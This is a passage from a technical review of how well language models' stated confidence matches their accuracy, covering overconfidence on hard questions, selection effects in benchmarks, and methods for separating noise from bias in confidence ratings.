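Michael and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 and found an average confidence of 88% against an accuracy of 79%. Their published figures, averaged over the models, differ greatly between question sets.

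| Question set | Task | Accuracy | Average confidence | Mean gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles from a law school admission test | 58.6% | 84.0% | +25 |
| HaluEval | Judging ready-made answers, about half of them false | 52.1% | 68.9% | +17 |
| BoolQ | True-or-false trivia | 82.0% | 92.4% | +10 |
| LifeEval | Guessing a person's age at death | 53.4% | 60.6% | +7 |
| SciQ | Multiple-choice science questions | 96.2% | 91.0% | −5 |
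| SAT-EN | Reading comprehension from a college admission test | 94.4% | 82.0% | −12 |

Weighting these sets by their number of questions gives about 81% confidence and 72% accuracy, lower than the headline figures but with the same gap of nine points. The result therefore passes the first test on this mix of questions, about 40% of which come from BoolQ. Using only SciQ and SAT-EN would have shown underconfidence. The headline gap is slightly less than half the error rate of 21%, so its size alone does not rule out noise.

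The logic puzzles give stronger evidence. DeepSeek-R1, GPT-o3 and two Gemini models got about 96% of the 86 puzzles right, with an average confidence of 94%. The other seven models got 37% right, with an average confidence of 78%. On the same questions, the two groups differed by 59 points in accuracy but only 16 points in confidence. The weaker group's confidence exceeded its accuracy by 41 points, which is well above half its 63% error rate.

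In HaluEval, the models judged answers they had not chosen, so a high average confidence means that a model accepts too many answers rather than that it overrates its own ability. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 96% and GPT-o3 averaged 54%.

The finding reverses on the two easy sets, where confidence falls below accuracy. The scale-end effect accounts for part of this, since a model with 96% accuracy can be at most four points too confident. But the shortfall on SAT-EN is twice the six points that Juslin's noise model predicts for people at 100% accuracy. Both easy sets required a probability for every option, which might lower the figure for the chosen one, but the logic puzzles did too. "Overconfident" is a poor description of GPT-o3, whose confidence was below its accuracy on five of the six sets. On SAT-EN, its confidence averaged 76% while it got 98% right.

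### LifeEval

Comparing question sets mixes difficulty with subject and format. Michael and colleagues designed LifeEval to vary difficulty alone. A typical question gives a person's sex and current age, asks for a guess at the age of death, and asks how likely the guess is to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. If the person is now aged $a$, the guess is $k$ and the allowed error is $r$ years, the true chance is

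$$p=\sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r}S_i\,q_i,$$

where $S_i$ is the chance of surviving from age $a$ to age $i$, and $q_i$ is the chance of dying at age $i$ after reaching it. Both come from the life tables of the US Social Security Administration. For a guess of 78 with an allowed error of five years, the formula adds up the chances of dying at each age from 73 to 83.

The researchers had planned to mark each guess right or wrong but used these probabilities instead, which removes luck from the marks and, with it, the linear dependency that affects human studies. The models also guessed well. They all scored between 48.4% and 54.5%, and the best possible guesses would be right 56.8% of the time on average. Large differences between models must therefore come from confidence rather than skill at the task.

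Overconfidence survives on the hard questions but becomes underconfidence on the easy ones. With an allowed error of one year, average confidence was 34.2% and the true chance of being correct was 9.6%. With an allowed error of 20 years, confidence was 80.5% and the true chance was 92.0%. Confidence rose by about 0.56 percentage points for each point of true chance.

Those averages combine models that behaved very differently. For each model, the researchers regressed the gap between confidence and true chance on difficulty, which is one minus the best achievable chance. They call the slope of this regression the hard-easy coefficient. Because the guesses were close to the best possible, one minus this coefficient is roughly the slope of confidence on true chance. A coefficient of 1 means that confidence does not change with difficulty, and a coefficient of 0 means that it falls point for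 point as difficulty rises.

| Model | True chance, average | Average confidence | Hard-easy coefficient | Answers with strong signs of memorised life tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3 | 53.0% | 79.8% | 0.996 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 54.5% | 59.8% | 0.604 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 54.5% | 53.1% | 0.180 | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 54.4% | 57.2% | 0.053 | 71.5% |

Claude Haiku 3's stated confidence averaged about 80% at every level of difficulty. That is about 70 points too high when the true chance of a correct answer is 10%, and about 12 points too low when it is 92%. The model is underconfident on easy questions because its default is below 92%, not because it is cautious.

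DeepSeek-R1's confidence followed the true chance almost exactly, but it may have been recalling the tables from memory. The coefficient was again 0.053 for the 45 answers that showed no signs of this, though that is a small sample. Claude Sonnet 3.7 is better evidence that a model can do this without recalling the tables, because its coefficient was low and only one of its 751 answers showed strong signs of memorisation.

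Confidence had an average correlation of 0.94 with the true chance of being correct for the five models that their makers market as reasoning models, and 0.48 for the other six. A perfectly calibrated reporter with a correlation of 0.94 would have a reversed slope of 0.94², or 0.88. The reasoning models' average coefficient of 0.168 implies a reversed slope of about 0.83, so most of their hard-easy effect would appear in a calibrated reporter too. Their average confidence was also close to their average accuracy (53.5% and 54.2%), while the other six averaged 66.5% confidence and 52.8% accuracy. The reasoning models are mostly newer and larger, so the comparison does not show that reasoning itself made the difference.

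Grouping questions by allowed error still mixes answers with different probabilities of being right. A guess with a 20-year margin is almost certain to be right for a man of 80 but less so for a newborn. Both questions fall in the same group, and the group's average can hide errors in confidence on each. The regression on the best achievable chance is finer, but it treats a poor guess as if it were the best one. Llama 3.1 8B scored 48.4%, about six percentage points less than GPT-4o, so some of its apparent overconfidence comes from worse guesses.

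### Models and people on the same questions

*Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* compares five models with people on yes-or-no questions. Its 10,000 generated questions combine facts from Wikidata, an open database, so that a model would have to reason to answer them. People recruited online each answered ten questions from a subset of 2,000.

| | Accuracy | Average confidence | Slope of accuracy on confidence |
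|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 35% | 94% | 1.36 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61% | 94% | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 94% | 2.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 86% | 1.46 |
| GPT-o1 | 73% | 95% | 2.77 |
| People | 66% | 70% | about 0.5 |

All five models pass the first test. Their gaps range from 22 to 59 points, compared with four points for the people, and each is larger than half the model's error rate. If the reversed plots are roughly straight, each model was overconfident on all questions where its true chance of a correct answer was below a cutoff, which ranges from 86% to 95% across the models. For GPT-4o, regression without a mean gap could explain excess confidence only on questions where that chance was below 63%.

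The slopes show that models and people made different kinds of error. People's confidence was too extreme. When they said 100% they were right 81% of the time, and when they said 50% they were right 54% of the time. For four of the five models, the slope is above 1, so accuracy varied more than confidence did. These models kept their stated confidence near the top of the scale. GPT-4o was right about 80% of the time when it stated 100%, but only about 54% of the time when it stated 90%.

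The researchers interpret these steep slopes as a strong *Dunning–Kruger effect*, the tendency of people with little skill to overrate themselves. A simpler reading is that the models use a narrow range of confidence scores, in which small differences correspond to large differences in accuracy. Someone who knew the slope could convert GPT-4o's 90% into a usable 54%. The converted scores would still be weak at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Judging from the reported slopes and explained variance, the models' average confidence was only about one to six points higher on right answers than on wrong ones.

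### Large gaps and flat confidence

Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) report the largest gaps in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*. They gave five small models (3 to 8 billion parameters) questions from MMLU-Pro, each with ten possible answers. The models got 16% to 29% right, and their stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points higher, which puts their average confidence at roughly 85% to 98%. Noise could have raised that average to 65% at most. Confidence exceeded accuracy in all 22 combinations of model and prompt they analysed, and it still did for every model when they asked for a percentage instead of a decimal.

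On the same questions, the probability the same models assigned to the letter of their answer was 25 to 60 points below their stated confidence. Much of this overconfidence therefore arises when a model puts its confidence into words. The researchers could use only replies that contained a readable number, and they excluded any combination of model, wording and benchmark where fewer than 80% of replies did. With one wording, Mistral 7B fell below that threshold on every benchmark. If models fail to give a number mainly when they are unsure, dropping those replies raises the average stated confidence.

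*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* gives evidence that requires no grouping. The researchers asked separately about each of four options, exactly one of which was correct, so the four confidences should add up to 100%. When the prompt presented the answer as the model's own, the total averaged 198% to 315%, depending on the method. When a user supplied the answer, it averaged 135% to 243%. Noise could push the total up to 250%, because confidence in a wrong option near 0% has more room to rise than to fall. But noise would not explain why the total depends on who supplied the answer. Michael and colleagues rescaled such totals to 100%, which removes this kind of excess before the analysis.

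When questions are grouped by level, confidence changes little as accuracy falls. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested three older models on physics, chemistry and biology questions at high school, college and expert level. GPT-4o got 94.8% of the high school biology questions right, with an ECE of 2.9 points. On expert chemistry it got 35.0% right, with an ECE of 48.5 points. Almost all of that calibration error must be overconfidence, which implies an average confidence of about 84%. Confidence therefore fell by perhaps ten points between the two sets, while accuracy fell by 60.

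The researchers also asked the models how many of ten questions they could answer, without having them answer any. GPT-4o's error on expert chemistry fell from 48.5 to 16.1 points, but Claude 3 Sonnet's error on high school biology rose from 2.3 to 11.3 points. The method lowers confidence in general, so it reduces error on hard questions but increases it on easy ones. However, the researchers found that it also made GPT-4o's confidence more sensitive to difficulty.

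*Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports a similar result for models that rated the difficulty of tasks on a graduate economics exam. The models recognised the very hardest tasks, but their ratings of the rest hardly matched their success rates.

### Predicting success on long tasks

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) comes closest to having the data for a full analysis of confidence by true accuracy. The study tested three models on tasks that require running commands on a computer, such as repairing software or configuring a server. Before each task, a model read the description and estimated its chance of success five times. It then attempted the task up to 32 times, which gives a success frequency for every task.

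| Model | Success on the easier benchmark | Mean gap | Success on the harder benchmark | Mean gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 72.8% | +13 points | 62.3% | +15 points |
| Tmax-9B | 55.1% | +22 points | 31.5% | +24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.0% | +38 points | 21.6% | +41 points |

All three models pass the first test. On the harder benchmark, their predicted success also fell by eight or nine points for every ten-point fall in actual success. The hard-easy effect between the two benchmarks is therefore small, and most of the error is overestimation by a constant amount.

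Individual tasks could still look very different. Qwen3.5-9B predicted an 88% chance of success on one task that it failed in all 32 attempts, and an 18% chance on another that it solved once. Suvarna and colleagues report averages over tasks, so their results do not show how predictions vary with success frequency within a benchmark. Plotting each task's five estimates against its success rate over the 32 attempts would show this. None of the studies in this section publishes both readings for the same answers using each answer's true chance of being correct.

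GLM-5.2's gap also depends on the *harness*, the software that passes a model's commands to the computer. With four harnesses, its success rate on the easier benchmark ranged from 72.8% to 84.2%. The request for a prediction did not mention a harness, and GLM-5.2 predicted about 86%, which is 13 points above the lowest success rate and two points above the highest. Qwen3.5-9B would be overconfident by at least 37 points with any of the four harnesses.

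### Models from the second half of 2026

Most evidence on the newest models comes from outside the organizations that developed them. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) surveyed the technical reports of major models and describes OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 as the last to include calibration curves.

Some recent models have almost no gap between their average confidence and their accuracy. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) asked models whether portraits were real and compared their average confidence with their balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on real and on generated portraits). Most of the models tested in June were overconfident. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, had an average confidence of 87.5% and a balanced accuracy of 58.3%. Among the models tested in July, GPT-5.6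 Sol's average confidence was 0.1 points too high and Claude Fable 5's was 5.7 points too low. Part of this change may come from better accuracy, since a model that always states 90% confidence becomes calibrated once it is right 90% of the time.

The result depends on the task. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models answering questions as agents and examined answers with a stated confidence of at least 90%, which were the large majority. On these answers, OpenAI's model had a stated confidence of about 98% and an accuracy of about 82%. Anthropic's model was close to calibrated but became mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

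In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026), GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol judged whether texts contained false or unsupported statements. Their mean gaps between confidence and accuracy were 18 and 16 points, and their expected calibration errors (ECEs) were 18.7 and 15.7. A positive mean gap equals the ECE only when no confidence bin is underconfident. The two measures nearly match here, so both models were overconfident at practically every level of confidence. This strengthens the finding of overconfidence when judgments are grouped by confidence, but it does not replace grouping them by their true chance of being correct.

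The study also compared several specialised judging models. The dataset explained 58% of the variation in their mean gap, and the model explained only 15%, so a single figure for a model's overconfidence would depend heavily on the dataset used to measure it.

### The Dunning–Kruger effect in code models

*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) gave six models multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages. Weaker models were more overconfident than stronger ones, and models in general were more overconfident on languages they knew less well, such as COBOL and Prolog.

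As with the hard-easy effect, nearly constant confidence is enough to produce this pattern, even if weak models are no worse at judging themselves. On LifeEval, Claude Haiku 3 and DeepSeek-R1 were almost equally good at guessing lifespans, yet one had a hard-easy coefficient of 0.996 and the other 0.053, so the poor self-assessment there did not come from poor performance on the task.

The paper's main statistic, a correlation of 0.775, relates accuracy to the difference between two measures of confidence. One is the number a model states, and the other is a score built from asking the model which of two questions it is more confident about. This correlation does not measure the claimed effect, which is overestimation where performance is worse. Neither the difference nor its correlation with accuracy shows whether stated confidence is above accuracy. The correlation is also positive, so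 the difference is larger where performance is better.

The paper reports identical correlations and p-values for the 37 languages and the six models. The p-value of about 0.00000002 fits 37 cases, but with six, a correlation of 0.775 would give a p-value of about 0.07. The paper leaves open whether the effect is a statistical artefact. Its results suggest that confidence responds too little to difficulty, but they provide no good evidence for a separate Dunning–Kruger effect.

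### When calibration rankings reverse

Researchers often report that larger models, or models that reason before answering, are better calibrated. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, argue that much of this advantage comes from accuracy. If two models both state 100% confidence on every answer, the one that is right more often has a lower ECE.

They compared pairs of open-weight models in three ways designed to hold accuracy equal:

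- **Same outcomes.** They kept only questions that both models got right or both got wrong.
- **Same accuracy.** They gave more weight to the stronger model's wrong answers until its weighted accuracy matched the weaker model's.
- **Same answers.** They had both models judge a shared pool containing each model's answer.

The model with the lower ECE remained ahead under all three methods in only 28.3% of 120 comparisons. The ECE ranking is therefore fragile, but a reversal does not show that it was wrong, because the first two methods select or weight by outcome, which can make a calibrated model look miscalibrated.

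When two perfectly calibrated models are matched on accuracy, the matching method can determine which one appears better calibrated. Suppose one model has a 90% chance of being right on every question and states 90%, another has a 60% chance and states 60%, and their errors are independent. Both have an ECE of zero. They are both right on 54% of questions and both wrong on 4%, so if we keep only those questions, each model's accuracy is 54/58, or 93%. The stronger model then has a calibration error of three points and the weaker one an error of 33. If we instead reweight the stronger model's answers to 60% accuracy, its error becomes 30 points and the weaker model's stays at zero.

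Judging a shared pool avoids this problem because both models judge the same answers, which aren't selected by outcome. For stated confidence, only this method reversed the ranking in 7.5% of comparisons, while in 35% both outcome-based methods reversed it and this one did not. Many of the reversals may therefore come from conditioning on outcomes. Yang and colleagues show that a lower ECE is weak evidence that a model judges its own answers better. But someone who wants to treat a stated 90% as a 90% chance of being correct still needs the ordinary ECE.

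### Benchmarks built from questions that models failed

The mean gap is the same in both readings only if nobody chose the questions by outcome or by the model's confidence. Many benchmark makers choose by outcome, because questions that every model answers correctly no longer distinguish better models from worse ones.

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *From Conversation to Evaluation*, describe such a filter for SimpleDevQA, a set of questions about software development. They put 6,020 questions to four strong models and classed the 2,789 that all four answered correctly as easy. They then evaluated 21 models on the remaining, difficult questions, including GPT-4o, one of the four models used for filtering.

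Suppose four models each have an independent 80% chance of answering any question correctly and always state 80% confidence. All four are right on 41% of the questions. Removing those questions lowers each model's accuracy on the rest to (80 − 41)/59, or 66%. Each model still states 80% confidence, so a perfectly calibrated model appears 14 points overconfident.

Keeping only the questions that one model failed has a larger effect, whose size depends on whether the model repeats its mistakes. The calibrated reporter from the earlier example states 84% or 66% after a hint about each question's difficulty. On the 25 questions out of 100 that it gets wrong, its average confidence is 72%. If it answers them again with the same chance of getting each one right, it gets 66% right and appears six points overconfident. If it repeats its wrong answers, it appears 72 points overconfident. In Cacioli's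 data, Gemma 3 4B answered 85% of questions either always correctly or always incorrectly, which suggests that the larger figure can be closer to the truth for the model whose failures were used to select the questions. For other models, the inflation depends on how many mistakes they share with that model.

This matters for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. According to the news digest *Humanity's Last Exam* (2026), its makers built it to be too hard for all the AI systems available at launch. GPT-4o then scored 2.7% and DeepSeek-R1 8.5%. Scale AI, which helped create the exam, publishes a calibration error for each model based on the model's stated confidence. A large error on such a test means users should distrust the model's confidence on similar questions, but it can't be compared directly with a gap between confidence and accuracy on questions that weren't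 chosen to be hard for models.

Choosing questions by confidence creates the opposite problem. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometry that it gave at least a 50% chance of settling. After an audit, 87 remained. Its confidence separated the conjectures it settled from the others with an AUROC of 0.714. A calibrated model would remain calibrated after this selection, but a model with noisy confidence would tend to choose conjectures it had overrated. It would look overconfident on those even if its average confidence matched its accuracy over all conjectures.

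### Results under both tests

| Finding | Mean gap | Grouped by true chance or difficulty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over 11 models, Michael and colleagues | +9 points | Too high on hard sets, too low on easy ones | Survives on hard questions, reverses on easy ones |
| Claude Haiku 3 on LifeEval | +27 points | Near 80% at every difficulty | Survives below a true chance of about 80%, reverses above it |
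| Five reasoning models on LifeEval | −1 point | Confidence closely follows the true chance | No general overconfidence |
| Five models compared with people, *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* | +22 to +59 points | Too high over most of the range if the plot is roughly straight | Survives |
| Five small models on MMLU-Pro, Karmakar and Chatterjee | +60 to +78 points | Too high over most of the range on the same assumption | Survives |
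| Terminal tasks, Suvarna and colleagues | +13 to +41 points | Too high on both benchmarks; no averages by success frequency | Survives between benchmarks; cannot be told within them |
| GPT-6 Luna and Sol as judges, *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* | +18 and +16 points | No grouping by true chance | Passes the first test; the second cannot be told |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 on portraits, *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* | 0 and −6 points | No grouping by true chance | Fails the first test |
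| Dunning–Kruger effect, *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* | Larger for weaker models | Flat confidence would produce the same pattern | A separate effect cannot be told |
| Larger and reasoning models are better calibrated, Yang and colleagues | Not the measure used | Ranking often reverses when outcomes are matched | Cannot be told, because matching can itself cause reversals |
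| Overconfidence on benchmarks of failed questions | Inflated by the selection | Depends on how often models repeat mistakes | Cannot be told without unselected questions |

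## Separating noise from bias in stated confidence

Some of the mean gaps between confidence and accuracy are too large for noise to explain. A flat calibration curve is harder to interpret, because exaggeration and noise can produce the same curve. Researchers can often tell the two apart by asking a model more than once for its confidence in the same answer, since a tendency to exaggerate persists across requests and noise doesn't.

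### Repeatability

Suppose a model rates answer $i$ on request $j$. Its stated confidence has two parts:

$$C_{ij}=S_i+e_{ij}.$$

Here $S_i$ is the *stable confidence*, the average the model would give over an unlimited number of requests, and $e_{ij}$ is the departure from that average on one request. *Repeatability* is the share of the variance in stated confidence that persists when the question is asked again:

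$$\rho=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(S)}{\operatorname{Var}(S)+\operatorname{Var}(e)}.$$

If we ask the model twice for its confidence in each answer, the correlation between the first and second numbers estimates the repeatability, $\rho$. Repeatability depends on the questions as well as the model, because the same amount of noise lowers it more on a test where the model's stable confidence varies little between questions.

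### Correcting the slope

In the usual reading, confidence is the grouping variable, and noise in a grouping variable flattens the slope. Fresh error has no connection with the true chance of a correct answer, so it leaves the covariance between confidence and true chance unchanged and only adds to the variance of confidence. The observed slope $b$ is therefore $\rho$ times the slope for stable confidence, and dividing by repeatability recovers the latter:

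$$b_S=\frac{b}{\rho}.$$

Suppose a model has an average confidence of 80%, an accuracy of 70%, and a reliability diagram with a slope of 0.6. Its stated confidence has a standard deviation of 20 points across all answers and 10 points when it rates the same answer repeatedly. The variances are 400 and 100, so repeatability is (400 − 100)/400 = 0.75, and the corrected slope is 0.6/0.75 = 0.8. Noise accounts for half of the slope's shortfall from 1, and the other half is overextremity that would recur if the model rated the answers again.

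Grouping answers by the model's first confidence rating and averaging its second rating makes the same correction without assuming a straight line. In this example, answers the model first rated at 95% are right 79% of the time, a gap of 16 points. When the model rates those answers again, its confidence averages 80 + 0.75 × 15, or about 91%. Roughly four points of the gap were therefore noise, and about 12 remain.

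The reversed reading needs the earlier correction for noise in success frequency, but not this one, because fresh errors in confidence average out within each group of questions.

The correction can fail in at least three ways:

- **Rounding.** A model that turns every judgment between 92% and 97% into "95%" will repeat that number however often it is asked. The rounding error then counts as stable confidence. Rounding can also hide noise, since small changes in the underlying judgment never reach the page.
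- **The ends of the scale.** Near 100%, errors can only go down, so they don't average zero, and repeated requests settle on a number that is too low. The 100 questions in the opening example show how far this can mislead. If that model's errors were fresh each time, its stable confidence would be 84% on questions with a true chance of 90%, and 66% on those with a true chance of 60%. Repeatability would be 0.36 and the corrected slope 0.6/0.36, or 1.67. Stable confidence would look too cautious, although the model's only fault was noise.
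- **Errors shared by all repetitions.** If every request uses the same wording or shows the model the same faulty reasoning, any error this causes will recur and look like a stable tendency. Varying the wording would expose some of it.

### Testing overconfidence against error alone

Dividing by repeatability corrects a slope, whereas Budescu, Wallsten and Au (1997) tested overconfidence itself and found more of it in people than random error alone would produce. Their method draws partly on an earlier model of judgment by Wallsten and González-Vallejo.

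A similar test for a language model would first measure the noise by repeating the same requests. The researcher would then look for a set of true chances that, with this noise added, reproduces the observed spread of stated confidence. Simulating a calibrated but noisy model on that set would show how much overconfidence to expect from noise alone.

In the earlier set, half the questions have a true chance of 50% and half have 90%, and error either triples the odds or divides them by three. Error alone makes answers stated at 96.4% look 6.4 points overconfident. If a real model's answers at that level were right only 80% of the time, the gap would be 16.4 points, and error would not explain the other ten. Error alone would also put average confidence 2.1 points below accuracy, so a model with this much error whose average confidence matched its accuracy would be slightly more confident than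 a calibrated model with the same error.

Brenner (2000), in *Should Observed Overconfidence Be Dismissed as a Statistical Artifact?*, objected to dividing overconfidence into a true part and an artefactual part. The division depends on "true judgments", which Brenner considered an ambiguous construct of the model, and it gives them priority over the data people produced.

The objection is weaker for language models, since anyone can estimate stable confidence by averaging enough repeated ratings. It still has some force because, as the opening example shows, stable confidence may differ from the judgment that existed before the noise, and that judgment remains an assumption. A user who sees a single "95%" is also misled by the whole gap, whatever its source. Separating noise from bias matters more to someone trying to fix the problem, because averaging several ratings reduces noise but not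 stable bias.

### How noisy models are

In *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories*, Boubnovski Martell, Stoisser and colleagues (2026) showed two models their own reasoning, then repeatedly asked them to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. The typical spread of ratings on a single question differed greatly between settings.

| Question set | Model | Standard deviation of repeated ratings | AUROC of the ratings |
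|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (broad exam questions) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1 points | 0.63 |
| MMLU-Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.1 points | 0.74 |
| MedQA (medical exam questions) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.5 points | 0.79 |
| MedQA | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 points | 0.75 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.4 points | 0.63 |
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.7 points | 0.58 |

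The largest figure is close to the 14 points that Juslin and colleagues estimated for people. But some of the spread may be justified. If each rating followed a different line of reasoning, the differences in confidence could reflect how good the reasoning was.

Calculating repeatability from these spreads also requires knowing how much ratings vary between questions. If Claude's ratings on GPQA had an overall standard deviation of 20 points, their repeatability would be about 0.6, and noise alone could explain a slope of 0.6. With the same overall standard deviation on MMLU-Pro, repeatability would be 0.99 and noise would explain almost nothing. But if Claude's MMLU-Pro ratings had an overall standard deviation of only three points, noise of 2.1 points would reduce repeatability to about 0.5.

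Low noise does not make confidence informative either. Gemini's ratings on MMLU-Pro were the least noisy, but they separated right answers from wrong ones less well than Claude's much noisier ratings on MedQA.

Rounding is probably a larger problem than noise for many models. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models to state their confidence as an integer from 0 to 100 on exam questions, school mathematics and questions about common misconceptions. Each model's three most frequent numbers made up between 78% and 92% of its replies, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 numbers. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those. GPT-5.2 stated 95 on 42% of questions and was right on 85% of those.

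Dai and Wang ran the models at a temperature of 0, so measured repeatability would be close to 1 and the correction would change almost nothing. But repeating an identical request cannot show whether Gemini's stated confidence of 100 is a considered judgment of certainty or a default that the model writes on most questions.

Changing the scale can separate noise from bias in stated confidence. Dai and Wang raised the bottom of the scale from 0 to 60, while still telling the models that the lowest number meant no confidence and the highest meant absolute certainty. A model that followed the instruction would spread its replies over the new range, but the models' replies stayed near the top. The models also still preferred round numbers on unusual ranges such as 0 to 73.

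The habit affects the mean gap as well as the slope. A reply of 95 means 95% on a scale from 0 to 100, but on a scale from 60 to 100 it converts to (95 − 60)/40, or 87.5%. A model that wrote 95 on both would appear 7.5 points less confident on the second. A mean gap of only a few points may therefore reflect the scale more than the model.

### Confidence in the model's own answers

A more direct way to find bias is to change something that should not affect confidence and see whether average confidence shifts. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* tested six open models this way on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, by presenting the same answer as either the model's own or the user's.

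Confidence was higher when the answer appeared as the model's own, for every model and every measurement method. The average increase was 15.8 points for a probability read from the model's internal scores, 18.1 points for written percentages and 26.8 points for verbal categories. Individual increases ranged from 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 46 points for Qwen3 30B.

Noise could shift the averages if it were stronger under one framing, but it would pull them toward the middle of the scale. The average written percentage instead moved away from the middle, from about 61% to about 79%. This argument doesn't rule out noise for the internal probability, which rose from about 34% to about 50%.

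The experiment shows a bias but doesn't establish how confident the models should be. Only one of the four options was correct, so confidence should have averaged 25% across them, and any method that lowered confidence would have improved calibration. The models' preferred answers were right between 58% and 83% of the time, and attributing those answers to the user could make the models' confidence in them too low.

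The training that turns a raw model into an assistant added more error in these models than the chat format did. When the researchers measured confidence by the probability assigned to each answer letter, this training increased ECE by about 13 points on average, and adding the chat format increased it by less than three more.

### Confidence and commitment

Confidence may also follow a stable factor other than the chance of being right. In the Google DeepMind study *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) first had models answer questions and state their confidence. In a later step, each model saw its answer again and decided whether to give it to a user or reply "I don't know". Kumaran did not mention this choice in the first step.

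Four models took two multiple-choice tests without extended reasoning, making eight model-test combinations. For each, Kumaran used AUROC to measure how well confidence predicted the later decision and how well it predicted correctness, then calculated the difference between the two.

| Measure of confidence | AUROC for correctness | Median advantage in predicting the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Ten labelled categories | 0.53 to 0.65 | +0.13 |
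| Number from 0 to 100 | 0.51 to 0.68 | +0.20 |
| Calibrated probability of the chosen letter | 0.62 to 0.80 | +0.02 |

(The median for numbers leaves out one combination, in which over 98% of replies were 100.)

An advantage of this kind is not enough to show bias. The exact model from the first section is unbiased, since it states its true chance of being correct on every question. Its confidence predicts correctness with an AUROC of 0.70, because outcomes are partly luck. If it gave the user every answer stated at 90% and withheld every answer stated at 60%, its confidence would perfectly predict which answers it gave, with an AUROC of 1.00. The advantage would then be 0.30, larger than any Kumaran found.

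Kumaran tests for this problem by removing the part of stated confidence that the letter probability can predict. The remainder still predicted the decision, but its relationship with correctness fell almost to chance. The decision came from a separate request, so fresh noise in the stated confidence is unlikely to explain this result. More likely, something that carried over from one request to the next influenced both the stated confidence and the decision. The finding also held for four reasoning models.

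This is good evidence that confidence has a stable component that has little to do with accuracy, and averaging over repeated requests would not remove it. But the result does not imply that average confidence is too high, because this component could raise confidence on some questions and lower it on others. The models also withheld between 6% and 83% of their answers, so they do not all tend to commit to an answer.

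### Components that raise confidence in wrong answers

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of inflated confidence inside two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Each model answered a factual question and then rated its answer from 0 to 99. When the answer was wrong, the researchers replaced it with the correct one, left the rest of the text unchanged, and had the model give a rating again.

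They measured each model's internal preference for a set of high numbers (70 to 99) over a set of low ones (0 to 30) just before it wrote its rating. Changes in this preference correlated with changes in stated confidence at 0.82 for Qwen and 0.73 for Llama. They then selected the cases in which the preference for high numbers was much weaker for the correct answer than for the wrong one, and traced which internal connections produced the difference.

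Cutting 3,000 connections, less than 0.6% of the total in either model, removed between 74% and 79% of the preference for high numbers. The most important components were largely the same across three sets of questions.

Zhao and colleagues selected cases where the model preferred a wrong answer to the correct one, so these cases cannot show how common inflated confidence is. But they also tested their intervention on whole datasets. On PopQA, a set of trivia questions, they adjusted ten components while the model gave its rating. At the best setting for each model, ECE fell from 49 to 11 points for Qwen and from 57 to 2 points for Llama.

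Lowering ECE can weaken discrimination. The *Brier score*, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, penalises both poor calibration and poor discrimination. Llama's best Brier score was 0.146, at a milder setting with an ECE of 6.3 points. A stronger setting reduced ECE to two points but worsened the Brier score to 0.161. The stronger adjustment therefore seems to have removed some useful information along with the excess confidence.

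Random error cannot easily explain these results, because adjusting the same few components changed confidence across the whole dataset. The evidence for a specific mechanism is strong in these two models. The main evidence from other models is a similar result in one with 7 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether much larger models share the mechanism.

### What signal detection measures add

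Signal detection theory separates how well someone distinguishes two things from how readily they report one of them. AUROC applies this idea to confidence by measuring how well a model's confidence distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones. Its weakness is that it depends partly on how good the model is at the task, since better evidence for an answer is also better evidence about whether the answer is right.

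*Meta-d′* adjusts for this when a task has two possible answers. Suppose a model must label sentences as positive or negative, and it says "positive" for 84% of the positive ones and 16% of the negative ones. Converting each share to a position on the standard normal curve gives about +1 and −1, and the difference, about 2, is the model's sensitivity, or d′. Meta-d′ is the sensitivity that an ideal observer would need to produce the model's pattern of confidence ratings. If meta-d′ were 1.5, its ratio to d′ would be 0.75, which would mean that the confidence ratings reflected only part of the information available for the task.

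Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, calculated this ratio for GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 on three two-choice tasks. It was between 0.5 and 1 in every case, so all three models lost some information between answering and rating. When the task was to detect whether the word "the" had been deleted from a sentence, GPT-5's d′ was more than twice that of the other models. Its ratio was also higher, but the difference was too uncertain to be of practical importance.

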